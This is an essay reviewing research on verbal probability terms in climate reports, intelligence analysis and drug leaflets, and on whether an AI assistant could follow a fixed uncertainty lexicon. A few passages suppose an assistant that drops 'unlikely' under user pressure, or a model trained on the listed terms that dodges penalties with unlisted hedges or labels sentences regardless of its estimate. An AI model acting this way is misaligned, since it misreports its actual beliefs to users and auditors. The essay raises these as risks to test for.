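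The Melbourne readers also departed from the usual pull towards the middle. They took the extreme terms to be less extreme than the directive defines them, but they took the milder terms to be stronger. Their average for "likely" was 73%, which is inside the official band of 55–80% but well above its midpoint of 67.5%. An analyst who writes "likely" for a 57% chance is following the rules, but most readers will think the event is a good deal more probable than that.

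### Lexicons built from readers' own meanings

If readers won't learn the official meanings, an institution could define the terms the way readers already understand them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, call the result an evidence-based lexicon. They built two for the IPCC's main terms from the answers of over 300 Americans in the multi-country survey, who had given a lowest, best and highest figure for each term outside any sentence.

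The peak value method uses only the best estimates. The researchers plot how many people chose each figure for "unlikely" and how many chose it for "very unlikely", and put the boundary between the two words where the curves cross. The membership function method uses all three figures. Suppose a reader says that "likely" runs from 50% to 90% and is best at 70%. For that reader, 70% gets a score of 1, 50% and 90% get 0, and 60% gets 0.5 because it is halfway between 50% and 70%. The researchers average these scores over all readers and assign each word the range where its average is higher than any other word's.

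| Term | IPCC | Peak value | Membership function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 65–100% | 75–100% |
| Likely | over 66% | 45–65% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 15–45% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 0–15% | 0–15% |

Ho and colleagues tested the three sets of bands on British and Australian readers who had played no part in building them. Between 41% and 50% of the readers' estimates fell inside the new bands, compared with 25% to 27% for the IPCC's, even though the readers had access to the IPCC's table and had never seen the new bands. Wider bands explain little of this difference, since a random answer would land in the new bands 25% of the time and in the IPCC's 22% of the time.

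Despite this gain, the new bands have drawbacks. A climate scientist who is 95% sure would have to use the same word as one who is 76% sure, or find a stronger word that readers would probably also interpret as weaker than intended. "Likely" would cover some events that are less likely than not, because four words have to cover the whole scale and one of them must include 50%. Half the British answers still fell outside even the best of the new bands. Readers disagree with one another, so no boundaries can match them all.

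The gap between the official definitions and readers' understanding is smaller for ICD 203. The Melbourne team asked 809 people what each of the directive's seven terms meant out of context, and the lexicon they derived from the answers was fairly close to the official one. "Roughly even chance" matched almost perfectly. Readers assigned a higher probability to "almost no chance" than the directive does, and a lower one to "almost certainly".

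On this evidence, a company that wants its assistant's users to understand "very likely" without help would do better to copy the intelligence analysts' bands than the climate scientists'. Budescu recommends that the IPCC move in that direction too. He would keep its seven words, redraw the bands to follow public usage and meet end to end, and let authors narrow a range when the evidence allows. If "likely" meant 60–85% by default, for example, an author could write "likely (65–75%)".

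### What "unlikely" suggests besides a number

Readers can get the number right and still take a meaning from a word that its author didn't intend. In the Melbourne experiment, readers agreed less about the negative terms. Their best estimates for "unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 points, compared with about 13 for "likely". *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments, with 4,150 participants in total, on what else negative terms convey.

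Researchers first compared "unlikely" with "there is a small possibility". British participants gave the two phrases similar probabilities, about 19% and 15% on average. But the phrases direct attention to different outcomes. When participants completed a sentence about a possible flood, 91% of those who read that a flood was "unlikely" chose a reason against one, such as the area being far from the river, compared with 21% of those who read that there was "a small possibility" of a flood.

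The participants then imagined a televised discussion in which one climate scientist calls a temperature rise of 3°C "unlikely". About half (53%) thought this scientist disagreed with the others on the panel, and 15% thought the scientist agreed with them. When the scientist called it "a small possibility" instead, 22% inferred disagreement and 34% agreement. The researchers attribute this to ordinary conversation, where people say "unlikely" to contradict somebody who sounds too sure, so listeners hear a dispute even when a report only gives a low probability.

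In another task, the way people used a word did not match the number they gave it. The second experiment showed 481 people a graph of how many climate models projected each amount of sea-level rise and asked them to pick an amount that was "unlikely". 60% picked an amount that no model had projected, compared with 11% when the phrase was "a small possibility". When asked for a figure, the same group put "unlikely" at about 24%. Researchers who collected only numbers would conclude that these readers understood the word.

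The researchers also asked how many of 100 climate scientists would agree with a statement. When an IPCC statement said that warming of 3°C was "unlikely", the average answer was 42. Readers responded similarly to the positive phrase "a small probability" and the numerical "a 10–33% probability", with averages of 59 and 62. When the statement was reversed to say it was "likely" that warming would *not* reach 3°C, the average fell to 40. In another experiment, with newspaper headlines about rising temperatures, readers thought the "unlikely" forecast had less evidence behind it.

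These effects varied by forecast. For a forecast of less rain in Africa, the difference in perceived agreement was small and the difference in perceived evidence wasn't statistically significant. In the sixth experiment, wording mattered less when the forecast went beyond what people already expected, and the effect on perceived agreement disappeared for temperature forecasts that assumed high emissions. All the samples were British and nearly all the statements were about climate. Juanchich and colleagues still support using negative terms like "unlikely" for claims that people should set aside, such as the idea that current warming is natural.

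The words in the lower half of both official scales are almost all negative. This is a problem for a fixed lexicon because an assistant may use the same band for two purposes. It may say a lump is "unlikely" to be cancerous to reassure somebody, or mention a 15% risk because the person ought to get the lump checked. In the second case, "a small chance" is probably the better phrase. Some evidence suggests the choice affects what people do. In an earlier computer game that the researchers cite, players who read that a landslide was "unlikely" were less inclined to evacuate than players who read that it had "a small probability". A company could add positive phrases to the low bands, but it would then need a rule for when to use each.

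### Numbers in a conversation

Readers in these experiments used the links about one time in eight, even though the links were right beside the sentence. A table on a company's website is harder to reach, so the public version of the proposal, in which anyone can look up what the assistant means by "likely", would leave most users relying on their own meanings. It would still help auditors, who do look things up. Mouse-over notes work a little better on a computer, but they aren't available on phones.

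An assistant can put the range in the sentence instead. This is easier for an assistant than for the IPCC, which would have to change the format of long reports that governments must approve. The assistant only adds a few characters, and the company can make the change for everyone at once. The drawback is mostly tone, since OpenAI, for one, tells its models to leave out percentages unless somebody asks for them. Wintle and colleagues cite work in which readers stayed closer to the intended meaning when both ends of the range were explicit ("66–100%" rather than "over 66%").

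An assistant could also vary the range with the question. In the Illinois experiment, readers who saw narrower ranges than the IPCC's also gave narrower ranges. For "very likely", the typical width fell from 23 points to 11. So people notice when "likely (70–75%)" is more exact than "likely (55–80%)". But a reader who responds to the numbers this way may be getting very little from the word.

There is reason to be careful with the 66% and 82% achieved with brackets, because a participant who has just read "likely (55–80%)" can copy the numbers when asked what "likely" meant. Copying them shows that the participant could read the range, but not that they would remember it two paragraphs later or use it to make a decision. The wrong answers are what need explaining, and if Budescu is right that people's own beliefs affect their answers, printing the numbers will not eliminate those errors.

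Unlike readers of a report, users of an assistant can ask what it means by "likely", but few will think to. Budescu and colleagues describe an "illusion of communication", in which people assume that everybody understands these words as they do. People under that illusion have no reason to ask, so the assistant has to give the range without being asked.

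## Do the experts bound by a lexicon follow it?

Writers, unlike readers, can be required to learn what "likely" officially means. American analysts must use their table, and the IPCC trains its authors in its own. Checking whether they comply is hard because it requires knowing what probability the writer had in mind. Dhami (2018) notes in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis* that even analysts who have to work out a number usually leave it out of the finished report. Most of the evidence on compliance is therefore indirect.

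### The words analysts choose

Dhami, a psychologist, got round the problem by supplying the probabilities herself. She showed 26 working analysts from one British intelligence organisation eleven circles, which ranged from 0% to 100% black in steps of 10, with the rest grey. She asked them to imagine a pointer spinning over each circle and stopping at random, and to describe in words, without numbers, the chance of its landing on black. If an analyst typed "quite likely" for a circle that was 70% black, Dhami knew what the phrase meant to that person.

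Together, the analysts used 160 phrases, or 145 if variants such as "possible" and "possibly" count as one. Each analyst used about ten. Half of the analysts used "likely" and 58% used "unlikely", but only 39 of the phrases appeared in more than one person's answers. Analysts used "possible" for chances ranging from 10% to 60%.

Dhami then compared the answers with the American table and with the list used by Britain's Defence Intelligence, which has six steps and, like Kent's chart, leaves gaps between them.

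| Phrase | Where the analysts used it | American band | British band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 10–40% | 20–45% | 15–20% |
| Likely | 60–80% | 55–80% | 55–70% |
| Probable | 60–90% | 55–80% | 55–70% |
| Very likely | 70–90% | 80–95% | not listed |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | not listed | 75–85% |
| Almost certain | 90% | 95–99% | over 90% |

The analysts' "likely" fits the American range, but the British list uses "highly likely" for 80%. The analysts' "unlikely" covers a far wider range than the British one.

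Five of the fourteen American phrases went unused, and Dhami takes this as a reason to build lexicons from the language analysts already use. But the task explains four of the five. Someone looking at a circle that is exactly half black has no reason to write "roughly even chance" or "roughly even odds", and no circle showed the 1–5% or 95–99% that "almost no chance" and "nearly certain" stand for. Only "highly improbable" is left unexplained. The British result is harder to explain this way. "Realistic possibility" officially covers 25% to 50%, and three of the circles fell in that range, but nobody used the phrase. One Canadian military intelligence unit banned it.

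Dhami measured the habits that a lexicon has to overcome, not whether analysts follow one. The American directive doesn't apply to British analysts, and she asked them how they would describe a circle, not how they would word an estimate.

Analysts' habits in using uncertainty phrases differ mostly from person to person. Dhami summarises a study in which 119 CIA analysts together listed 170 phrases, though each could list no more than twelve. Each analyst was fairly consistent in their own ranking of the phrases. In another experiment, which Dhami worked on, 61 Canadian and British analysts rated how well different percentages matched the official terms. They put the terms in roughly the official order but gave them different numbers.

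Wording varies in finished reports too. In *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates*, Kesselman (2008) searched American estimates from the 1950s to the 2000s for 63 words and phrases and concluded that analysts had never been consistent. The most common word was "will", while "very likely" and "very unlikely", now official terms, were fairly rare. The council that produces the estimates introduced a standard list only in the mid-2000s, so her count mostly covers reports written before analysts had one to follow.

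### The confidence ratings

American analysts have long struggled with the other half of their system, the confidence ratings. Researchers at the National Intelligence University, which teaches the agencies' staff, reviewed the ratings in a short paper that uses information up to April 2019 and that ODNI released in June 2024. The first version of ICD 203, in 2007, told analysts to state their level of confidence and explain it, but didn't define the levels. Most agencies settled on high, moderate and low, but disagreed about what justified each rating. They all put the quality of the sources first. Some also weighed the number of assumptions behind a judgement, the difficulty of the question, or the chance of deception.

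Sentences that gave a likelihood and a confidence rating together confused senior readers. In 2013 a senior official told the analysts who write for the president to put the two in separate statements, and the 2015 directive adopted the idea. Agencies were still issuing new guidance on the subject in December 2018.

Putting likelihood and confidence in separate sentences doesn't solve the underlying problem, because good sources and few assumptions raise both. The university's researchers give the example of an analyst who writes that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade Freedonia tomorrow, then adds that confidence in this judgement is low. They call the pair nonsensical. An analyst with such poor grounds shouldn't be 95% sure of an invasion.

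They also had the impression that most reports defaulted to "moderate". They give no count, but if they are right, readers learn very little from the rating. Their paper isn't evidence that analysts misuse the seven probability terms, which have numbers attached. But it matters to a company that also wants its assistant to grade its evidence. Unless the company defines what "moderate" requires, the model will have to guess which rating applies, and "moderate" is a safe guess for a model too.

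### Climate authors and their two scales

The IPCC gave its authors a grid for working out confidence ratings, but they still mix the ratings up with the likelihood terms. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed experts who were working on the IPCC's reports in 2018. The experts saw pairs such as "likely" with "high confidence" and gave the lowest and highest probability they thought each pair implied. An answer counted as accurate if the whole range fell within the official band.

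| What the experts read | Answers inside the official band |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

The experts did much better with "high confidence" than the Illinois volunteers, who passed the same kind of test about one time in seven even with the table available. But half the ranges given for "likely" by people who write these reports didn't fit its definition.

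Adding "medium confidence" to a likelihood term widened the experts' ranges and pulled them towards 50%. By the rules it should have done neither, since each term's probability band is the same whatever the confidence rating. The experts seem to have blended the term and the rating into a single figure. In their defence, the guidance rules out this pairing, so it should be rare. But the survey took one such sentence from an IPCC report: it was "very unlikely", with medium confidence, that average temperatures in 2016–2035 would be more than 1.5°C above those of the late nineteenth century.

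In interviews about two special reports from 2019, one on land and one on the oceans and ice, authors disagreed about how the likelihood and confidence scales relate. Most thought that a likelihood term gives the result of a climate model or statistical analysis, while the confidence rating shows how far the authors trust that result. One thought the two scales expressed the same degree of trust, one in numbers and the other in words. So when the ocean report says that Arctic sea ice has "very likely" decreased in every month of the year, readers can't tell whether 90–100% is the output of an analysis the authors might still doubt or the authors' own judgment.

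The team that wrote about glaciers had data that would have supported likelihood terms, but they wrote "medium confidence" instead because they thought the models behind the long projections were too simple. One of them admitted that they hadn't done this every time.

The choice of scale also depends on the author's field. In the 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming, 71% of the likelihood terms appeared in one chapter, which had 42% of the report's authors from the physical-science working group. In the summary for policymakers, the part most people read, likelihood terms made up 6.4% of the uncertainty language. In the summaries of the land and ocean reports, confidence ratings made up more than 93%. The table of percentages therefore applied to little of the uncertainty language in these summaries. Few physical scientists worked on the land and ocean reports, so the pattern may not hold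 for the main assessments.

Kause and colleagues also asked how often people follow the guidance on confidence. Of the physical scientists, 81% answered "always" or "very frequently", compared with 53% of the social scientists and 50% of the engineers. Only 16 physical scientists answered, so the 81% is 13 people describing their own conduct, and I wouldn't rely on the exact gap.

### Why writers depart from the list

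Habit is part of the reason experts don't always follow the lexicon. One IPCC author's instinct when weighing evidence was to write "likely" or "unlikely", and the author had to stop and find a phrase like "it is expected that" instead. Other authors didn't always notice the habit. A chapter of the land report predicts that large changes in land use "will likely be necessary", apparently using "likely" in its everyday sense, without an assigned probability.

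A language model could have at least as much trouble following a lexicon. It learned English from text in which nearly everybody used "likely" loosely, and a company would be adding its definitions on top of that. But one of the climate authors wished for somebody outside the chapter team to police the wording, and a company could do part of that job by running a short program on every reply. The program could find uncertainty phrases that aren't on the list before the user sees them, though it couldn't tell whether "likely" was the right choice from the list.

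Writers who can't use "likely" loosely can still be vague by using phrases the lexicon doesn't cover, such as "it is expected that". If training penalised a model only for misusing the listed terms, the model might learn to do the same, so an auditor would have to count unlisted hedges as well.

Training didn't resolve the IPCC's difficulties with its uncertainty scales. IPCC authors working on the land and ocean reports heard presentations on the scales at their first three meetings, and some veterans thought these were much better than earlier ones. But 51% of the land report's lead authors and 61% of the ocean report's hadn't worked on any of the recent main assessments. Several people wanted practice with examples from their own chapters. Most authors do this work on evenings and weekends, on top of their jobs, and some added the uncertainty terms only when the text was nearly finished.

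A model doesn't forget its training between reports, as an expert with another job might. But companies often replace their models, and a new one may not use the table as the old one did, so somebody has to test each release. If the table is only in a prompt, the model might also follow it less closely as a conversation gets longer. Like experts who add the terms at the end, a model could draft its answer first and then insert terms from the list, labelling sentences it had already written regardless of its estimate.

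Some writers have a reason to stay vague. Dhami cites Canadian analysts who were reluctant to give numbers partly because others could use the numbers to grade their forecasts. A company that sells an AI model has a similar reason, because a public table defining the model's uncertainty terms would let outsiders score the product, which could hurt the company's reputation.

Other people also have a say in the text. Kent's drafters couldn't refuse the CIA director's revisions, and IPCC authors need governments to approve each summary sentence by sentence. *Uncertainty* describes the 2021 session, where Saudi delegates kept challenging words that weren't on the IPCC's scales. They objected to "unequivocally", and the meeting kept the idea but replaced "climate system" with "atmosphere, ocean, and land". They also objected to "dominant" because it wasn't an official term. German delegates instead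 asked why the finding that land will keep warming more than the ocean was called "virtually certain" and not simply stated as a fact.

The chapter presents the Saudi objections as a way of slowing the meeting down. The closed list gave delegates grounds to challenge any sentence that strayed from it. These exchanges are better evidence of delay than of distortion, since the authors explained their reasoning and mostly kept their meaning. Governments also influence, less visibly, which findings reach the summary. One author expected them to ask why they were being told about findings in which the IPCC had low confidence, and such findings mostly stay in the chapters.

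An assistant has a user to satisfy rather than delegates, and that user may repeatedly object to the word "unlikely." If the assistant switches to "possible" without learning anything new, it has changed its estimate only because of pressure. Researchers could test for this by having users keep objecting without offering evidence.

Sometimes the terms don't suit the evidence. One respondent to the survey by Kause and colleagues asked about "the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things". Another, who works on human behaviour and values, complained of being "shoehorned into current confidence language guidelines". A third doesn't use likelihood terms or confidence ratings, and only describes how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. When the survey described robust evidence but low agreement, 14% of the experts declined to give a confidence rating, compared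 with 3% when the evidence was robust and agreement was high.

More training wouldn't solve this, because the difficulty is in the subject matter, and a model would face the same problem when users asked about it. The experts could at least decline to answer. A model trained to attach a listed term to every claim would also attach one to a claim about neoclassical economics, and the user would see the same "likely" as in a weather forecast.

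## Can one scale serve every subject and language?

Suppose a medicine gives a headache to 5% of the people who take it. Under European Commission guidance for drug labels, headache is a "common" side effect. On the IPCC's scale, a 5% chance is "very unlikely". Under ICD 203, the standard for American intelligence analysts, it could be either "very unlikely" or "almost no chance", because the two bands meet at 5%.

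Vanderbilt Health's *AI gets risk wrong in the clinic* (2026) lists the European terms for side effects: "very common" if they affect more than 1 person in 10, "common" up to 1 in 10, "uncommon" up to 1 in 100, "rare" up to 1 in 1,000 and "very rare" up to 1 in 10,000. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) describes the US National Weather Service's 1984 rules, which allowed three phrases for the chance of rain: "slight chance" for 10% or 20%, "chance" for 30% to 50%, and "likely" for 60% or 70%.

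| Scale | A 5% chance | A 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC, main terms | very unlikely | about as likely as not |
| IPCC, additional terms | extremely unlikely | more likely than not |
| ICD 203 | almost no chance, or very unlikely | likely |
| European side-effect terms | common | very common |
| US weather service, rain (1984) | no term | likely |

The disagreement over 60% is only about where "likely" begins, so a committee could settle it by moving one boundary. That would not reconcile "common" with "very unlikely", because "common" describes how often a side effect occurs among many patients and "very unlikely" describes one patient's chance of getting it. A pharmacist who serves hundreds of patients will often see a side effect that affects one in twenty, though each patient will probably not get it. If a patient reads in the leaflet that headaches are "common" and an assistant then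 says the patient is "very unlikely" to get one, the patient may well think that the leaflet or the assistant is wrong.

Even within medicine, "rare" has two official meanings. The US National Institutes of Health counts a disease as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 Americans at a time, or fewer than 1 in 1,650 by Vanderbilt Health's calculation. A condition that affects 1 person in 1,200 is therefore too common to count as a rare disease, but would be rare as a side effect.

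### Frequent events and severe ones

Wallsten and Budescu set two conditions for a standardized scale. People must be able to put aside the meanings they usually give the words, and the words must mean the same thing in every context.

Professional weather forecasters are good subjects for testing the first condition, since their employer had given "chance" an official meaning. In *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* (1986), Wallsten and colleagues asked forecasters to interpret statements about medical situations. (A base rate is how often a kind of event happens in general.) The forecasters took a "chance" that an ankle twisted in a soccer game was sprained rather than broken to mean 39% on average. They took a "chance" of a life-threatening reaction to a flu shot to mean 18%, which is a "slight chance" on their own scale.

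The forecasters' answers suggest that a definition learned for one subject doesn't automatically carry over to another. An assistant's users would have to carry it over themselves if they learned "likely" from questions about trains and then asked about a biopsy. Wallsten and Budescu's conclusion that meanings "cannot be legislated" goes further than the experiment supports, because a forecaster has no reason to suppose that a doctor follows the weather service's rules.

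A bad reaction to a flu shot is rarer and worse than a sprain, so this experiment can't separate frequency from severity. The second experiment isolated frequency by giving students pairs of forecasts on similar subjects that differed only in how probable the event was beforehand (its base rate), as judged by a separate group. The students' numbers rose steeply with the base rate for neutral words like "possible" and stronger ones like "usually", but much less for weak words like "rarely". Their answers looked like some kind of average of the word's meaning and the base rate.

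If "likely" meant 70% on its own and readers averaged that with an event's base rate, they would take it to mean 83% when the base rate is 96% and 40% when it is 10%. Under ICD 203, those probabilities are "very likely" and "unlikely". Whether the readers are making a mistake depends on whether the forecaster has already accounted for the base rate. A forecaster who calls rain "likely" in a desert has presumably allowed for the dry climate, so a reader who lowers the figure for that reason counts the climate twice. But a reader who doubts that a chatbot considered the climate has some reason to lower the figure.

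The evidence is mixed on whether an outcome's severity changes how people interpret probability words. Weber and Hilton studied this with 85 undergraduates in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990). Patt and Schrag describe one of the experiments in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*. Students estimated the number a doctor had in mind when speaking of, say, a "slight chance" of warts, stomach ulcers or skin cancer. At first they gave lower numbers for the more serious conditions, probably because serious illnesses are usually rarer. When told that the conditions were equally common, they gave numbers that rose with severity, then fell again as the conditions became life-threatening. Weber and Hilton also found strong effects of context that neither frequency nor severity explained. By contrast, Wallsten and Budescu cite a 1991 study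 in which cancer patients interpreted the same words similarly whether the possible result of a blood transfusion was illness or death.

Patt and Schrag tested 152 science students at Boston University. Half played television forecasters, who knew an event had a 10% chance of happening and had to describe it with one of the seven terms the IPCC then used. The other half played viewers, who heard the event was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" and had to choose a probability range. In each half, the event was a hurricane striking Boston for some students and early snow flurries for others.

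The forecasters chose stronger words for the hurricane than for the flurries. The viewers gave the hurricane lower probabilities, most often 1–10%, compared with 10–33% for the flurries. Patt and Schrag see a balance in which speakers exaggerate the chance of a disaster and listeners expect this and correct for it. A fixed lexicon would stop speakers from exaggerating, but listeners would keep correcting, so they would underestimate the chance of the worst outcomes.

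The study is small, with about 38 students per version, and the viewers may simply have thought that hurricanes seldom reach Boston. The argument still matters to a company that wants its assistant to use "unlikely" in the same way for a delayed parcel and a stroke. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn IPCC authors that readers may interpret the terms differently depending on the consequences they imagine, but the bands are not adjusted for this.

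Giving a number doesn't remove these effects either. In *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70%*, Windschitl and Weber told people that a traveller had a 30% chance of catching mild malaria. People who thought the destination was Calcutta tended to call this "somewhat unlikely", while those who thought it was Honolulu tended to call it "quite unlikely". When asked later to recall the figure, the Calcutta group remembered a higher one.

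### What chatbots take "rare" to mean

Patients understand the European terms even less well than the Illinois volunteers understood the IPCC's. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how lay people interpret such words. The average estimate for "rare" ranged from 7% to 21% across studies, and the pooled estimate was 10%, a hundred times the official maximum.

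A chatbot that helps patients with their leaflets would need to know the official meaning of the terms. In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) tested four chatbots in March 2025: ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They sent each model 800 prompts, written like patients' questions, about the meaning of ten terms. Some concerned a severe condition and others a mild one, and some sounded anxious.

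In the first experiment, where the models could answer as they liked, ChatGPT-4o gave no number in 93.5% of its replies, Gemini in 93.0%, Grok in 76.1% and Claude in 30.9%. Anxious wording multiplied the odds of getting no number by about 4.6, and a severe condition by about 3.3. In 10 of the 12 samples that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed on this point, most patients preferred numbers, alone or with words.

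For the second experiment, the researchers added an instruction requiring the models to give a single probability. The figures below are for mild conditions and calm questions.

| Term | European guidance | Lay people, pooled average | Average of the four models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 10% | 4.2% | 1.6%, 6.0% |
| Uncommon | 0.1–1% | 17.6% | 11.8% | 9.5%, 15.0% |
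| Common | 1–10% | 58.7% | 36.2% | 16.5%, 65.5% |
| Very common | over 10% | 60.1% | 64.8% | 41.8%, 80.0% |
| Likely | none | 71.9% | 69.1% | 66.8%, 74.2% |

A model that takes "rare" to mean 4.2% would suggest to a patient that 42 people in 1,000 get the side effect, when the leaflet means 1 at most. The models' averages for the first three terms lie between the public's and the regulator's, but much nearer the public's. The four models' estimates for "likely" were within 8 points of one another and close to lay people's, but their estimates for "common" were 49 points apart. A word for the probability of a single event seems easier to pin down than a word for how often something happens, perhaps because the meaning of "common" always depends on what the frequency is compared with.

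Jackson and colleagues also found that anxious wording or a severe condition changed the number a model gave for a term by a statistically significant amount in 33 of 40 pairings of a model with a term. So a worried patient and a calm one could ask the same model about the same word and get different risk estimates. The researchers didn't try giving the models the European table, which might have removed much of this variation. Newer models may also do better.

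Giving patients the table does not fully correct their estimates. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes a study of 120 patients taking statins. Those told that a side effect was "common" estimated its probability at 34.2% on average, while those who also saw the numerical equivalent estimated 8.1%. For "rare", the averages were 18.0% and 2.1%, so even patients who saw the figure overestimated the risk at least twentyfold. In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, people put a "very common" effect at about 75%, and those who read "very common, 40 out of 100" still put it at 54%, which may be because the word raised their estimates.

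### Risks far below 1%

The lowest band of the IPCC scale, "exceptionally unlikely," runs from 0 to 1%, so it covers both a one-in-200 risk and a one-in-a-million risk. If a million people take a medicine, the first risk would harm about 5,000 of them and the second about one. Daily risks of 0.9% and 0.001% would also share the label, but over 30 days the first adds up to about a 24% chance of harm and the second to about 0.03%.

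ICD 203 has no term below 1%, so an analyst who puts an event at 0.3% would have to round up to "almost no chance", which starts at 1%. This probably matters little to intelligence agencies, because few analysts could justify choosing 0.3% over 1% in a judgement about a foreign government. Drug regulators, however, can count cases among large numbers of patients. Three of the five European terms lie below 1%, which leaves a single term for everything above 10%, so a leaflet describes a 12% risk and a 90% risk with the same words.

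Each institution divides its scale most finely where its own readers make decisions, so a scale for every subject would need fine divisions throughout. Such a scale could keep the IPCC's main terms but replace the lowest one with European-style steps, each a tenth of the one above. It would need four of these steps to get from 1% down to one in a million, making ten terms in all. Wallsten and Budescu describe standardized scales as having 7 to 13 terms, so ten is not unusual. But the Illinois volunteers gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same median, and would hardly have been able to distinguish four terms for probabilities below 1%.

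Patt and Schrag cite research in which people mostly treated a small probability either as zero or as a threat that called for action. They also report that large consensus bodies such as the IPCC were less likely than smaller groups to give details about a rapid collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, a remote but disastrous possibility. One explanation was that the experts couldn't agree on a probability, and another was that authors feared any mention would do more harm than good. An assistant also has to decide whether to mention a remote risk when somebody asks about a routine operation that kills one patient in 100,000. If its lexicon has no suitable word, it is a little more likely to leave the risk out.

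### Claims with no agreed probability

Wallsten and Budescu argue that a probability can be no more precise than the event it describes. In their example, a forecaster can sensibly say there is a "good chance" that the temperature at noon will exceed 75°F, because a thermometer will show whether it did. It makes less sense to say there is a 70% chance that noon will be warm, because people may look at the same thermometer and disagree about whether it was warm.

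Many claims in history and law use words that have no agreed definition. If a student asks whether the Treaty of Versailles was a major cause of the Second World War, "likely" under ICD 203 would mean a 55–80% chance of something no observation could confirm, because historians also disagree about what makes a cause major. But if a tenant asks whether a lease clause is unfair and a court will eventually rule on it, "likely" could refer to the chance that the court will find it unfair, as long as the assistant says so.

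Mastrandrea and colleagues planned for such cases. They sort findings into six situations, from a variable that is ambiguous or poorly understood up to one with a full probability distribution, and authors use likelihood terms only from the fourth onward. In the first, authors are not allowed to give even a confidence rating. They describe the evidence and the agreement, and explain what the answer depends on. An assistant with a fixed vocabulary could also be allowed to skip the standard terms, though a company would have to watch how often the model did so. Three of the four chatbots that could avoid giving patients numbers did so most of the time.

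Experts can also disagree about a claim that is clear. Patt and Schrag mention interviews with climate scientists in which many of the ranges they gave didn't overlap. If half the specialists on a question put the probability at 10% and the other half at 90%, an assistant that averaged them would get 50% and report a "roughly even chance", which none of them believes. ODNI tells analysts to alert readers to significant differences in judgement, such as a split between two agencies. An assistant could do the same, but it would need a sentence to describe the two camps, because no single term from the list could.

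### Other languages

The multi-country survey of the IPCC's terms showed that people misread uncertainty terms in other languages as well as in English. Context also affects how people read them in other languages. In a study of 24 French expressions reported by Wallsten and Budescu, people gave higher numbers to the same phrase in forecasts that a child would pass a test than in forecasts that the child would fail. But much of the evidence on particular words comes from English. Andreadis and colleagues excluded studies in other languages in case translation differences distorted the results, and 31 of their 33 studies were from Britain, the United States and Australia.

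A company whose assistant speaks many languages could keep the same probability ranges and translate only the words, so that the Spanish, Hindi or Chinese term for "likely" also meant 55–80%. An auditor could then use one table for every language. But speakers of each language have their own sense of the word, so speakers of some languages would misread it more than speakers of others.

The other way is to fit the bands to what speakers of each language already mean, using surveys like the one from which Ho and colleagues built their evidence-based lexicons. Each language would need its own survey, and the bands would probably not line up. A 60% chance might then be "likely" in English but fall short of the dictionary equivalent in another language. Two people who asked the same question in different languages would get answers that appeared to disagree, and anyone who translated one answer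 into the other language would change the estimate without noticing.

An assistant also does much of the translating itself. When a user asks in Spanish about an English climate report, the assistant can convert "likely" to the IPCC's 66–100% range and then choose a Spanish phrase for that range. Using the nearest Spanish word instead is quicker but loses the definition. A model may attach a different number to a Chinese word than to its English counterpart, and only testing in both languages can show whether it does. Giving probabilities as figures avoids most of these problems.

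### A table for each field

Medicine, climate science and intelligence could each keep their own table of uncertainty terms, and the assistant could use whichever fits the subject. This suits a product with one subject, like a hospital's chatbot, for the same reason that three phrases suited the weather service's rain forecasts.

Before 2010, the IPCC's working groups could choose among several approaches to describing uncertainty. According to an IPCC guidance note from that period, the natural and social sciences work with very different kinds of information. The common scale that followed didn't lead the groups to describe uncertainty in the same way. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* found that the second working group, which covers both natural and social science, had adopted the numerical terms but didn't use them very often.

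Separate tables cause the most trouble when one answer draws on two fields. Suppose a traveller asks whether to take malaria tablets, and the assistant estimates a 5% chance of catching malaria without them and a 5% chance that they will upset the traveller's stomach. Using the IPCC's terms for the disease and the European terms for the drug, it would reply that malaria is very unlikely and stomach upsets are common. Although the assistant applied both tables correctly, the traveller could easily conclude that the side effect is many times more probable than the disease, and decide not to take the tablets.

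Using one table per answer would prevent this, but "common" would then be the wrong word for a side effect that the traveller's leaflet calls common. Adding the figure to each term would make the two risks comparable, although people who read "very common, 40 out of 100" still overestimated the risk. A more modest rule would have the assistant use a field's terms only when quoting. The assistant would say that the leaflet calls stomach upsets common, meaning between 1 and 10 people in 100, and use its own scale for everything else.

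If each field had its own scale, somebody would have to decide where each field begins, since a forecast of deaths in a heatwave belongs to both medicine and climate science.

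## What numbers do language models attach to probability words?

A language model learns a sense of "likely" from its training text. A company that adopted a fixed lexicon would have to override that sense, so it helps to know what it is and how consistently the model uses it. The simplest way to find out is to give the model a word and ask for a probability.

### Words on their own

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign a whole number from 0 to 100 to each of eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". Each model answered ten times for each expression, which was presented without a surrounding sentence. The models ranged from small ones that anyone can download, such as Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers compared the models' numbers with Mosteller and Youtz's 1990 synthesis of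 20 studies of what people take such words to mean.

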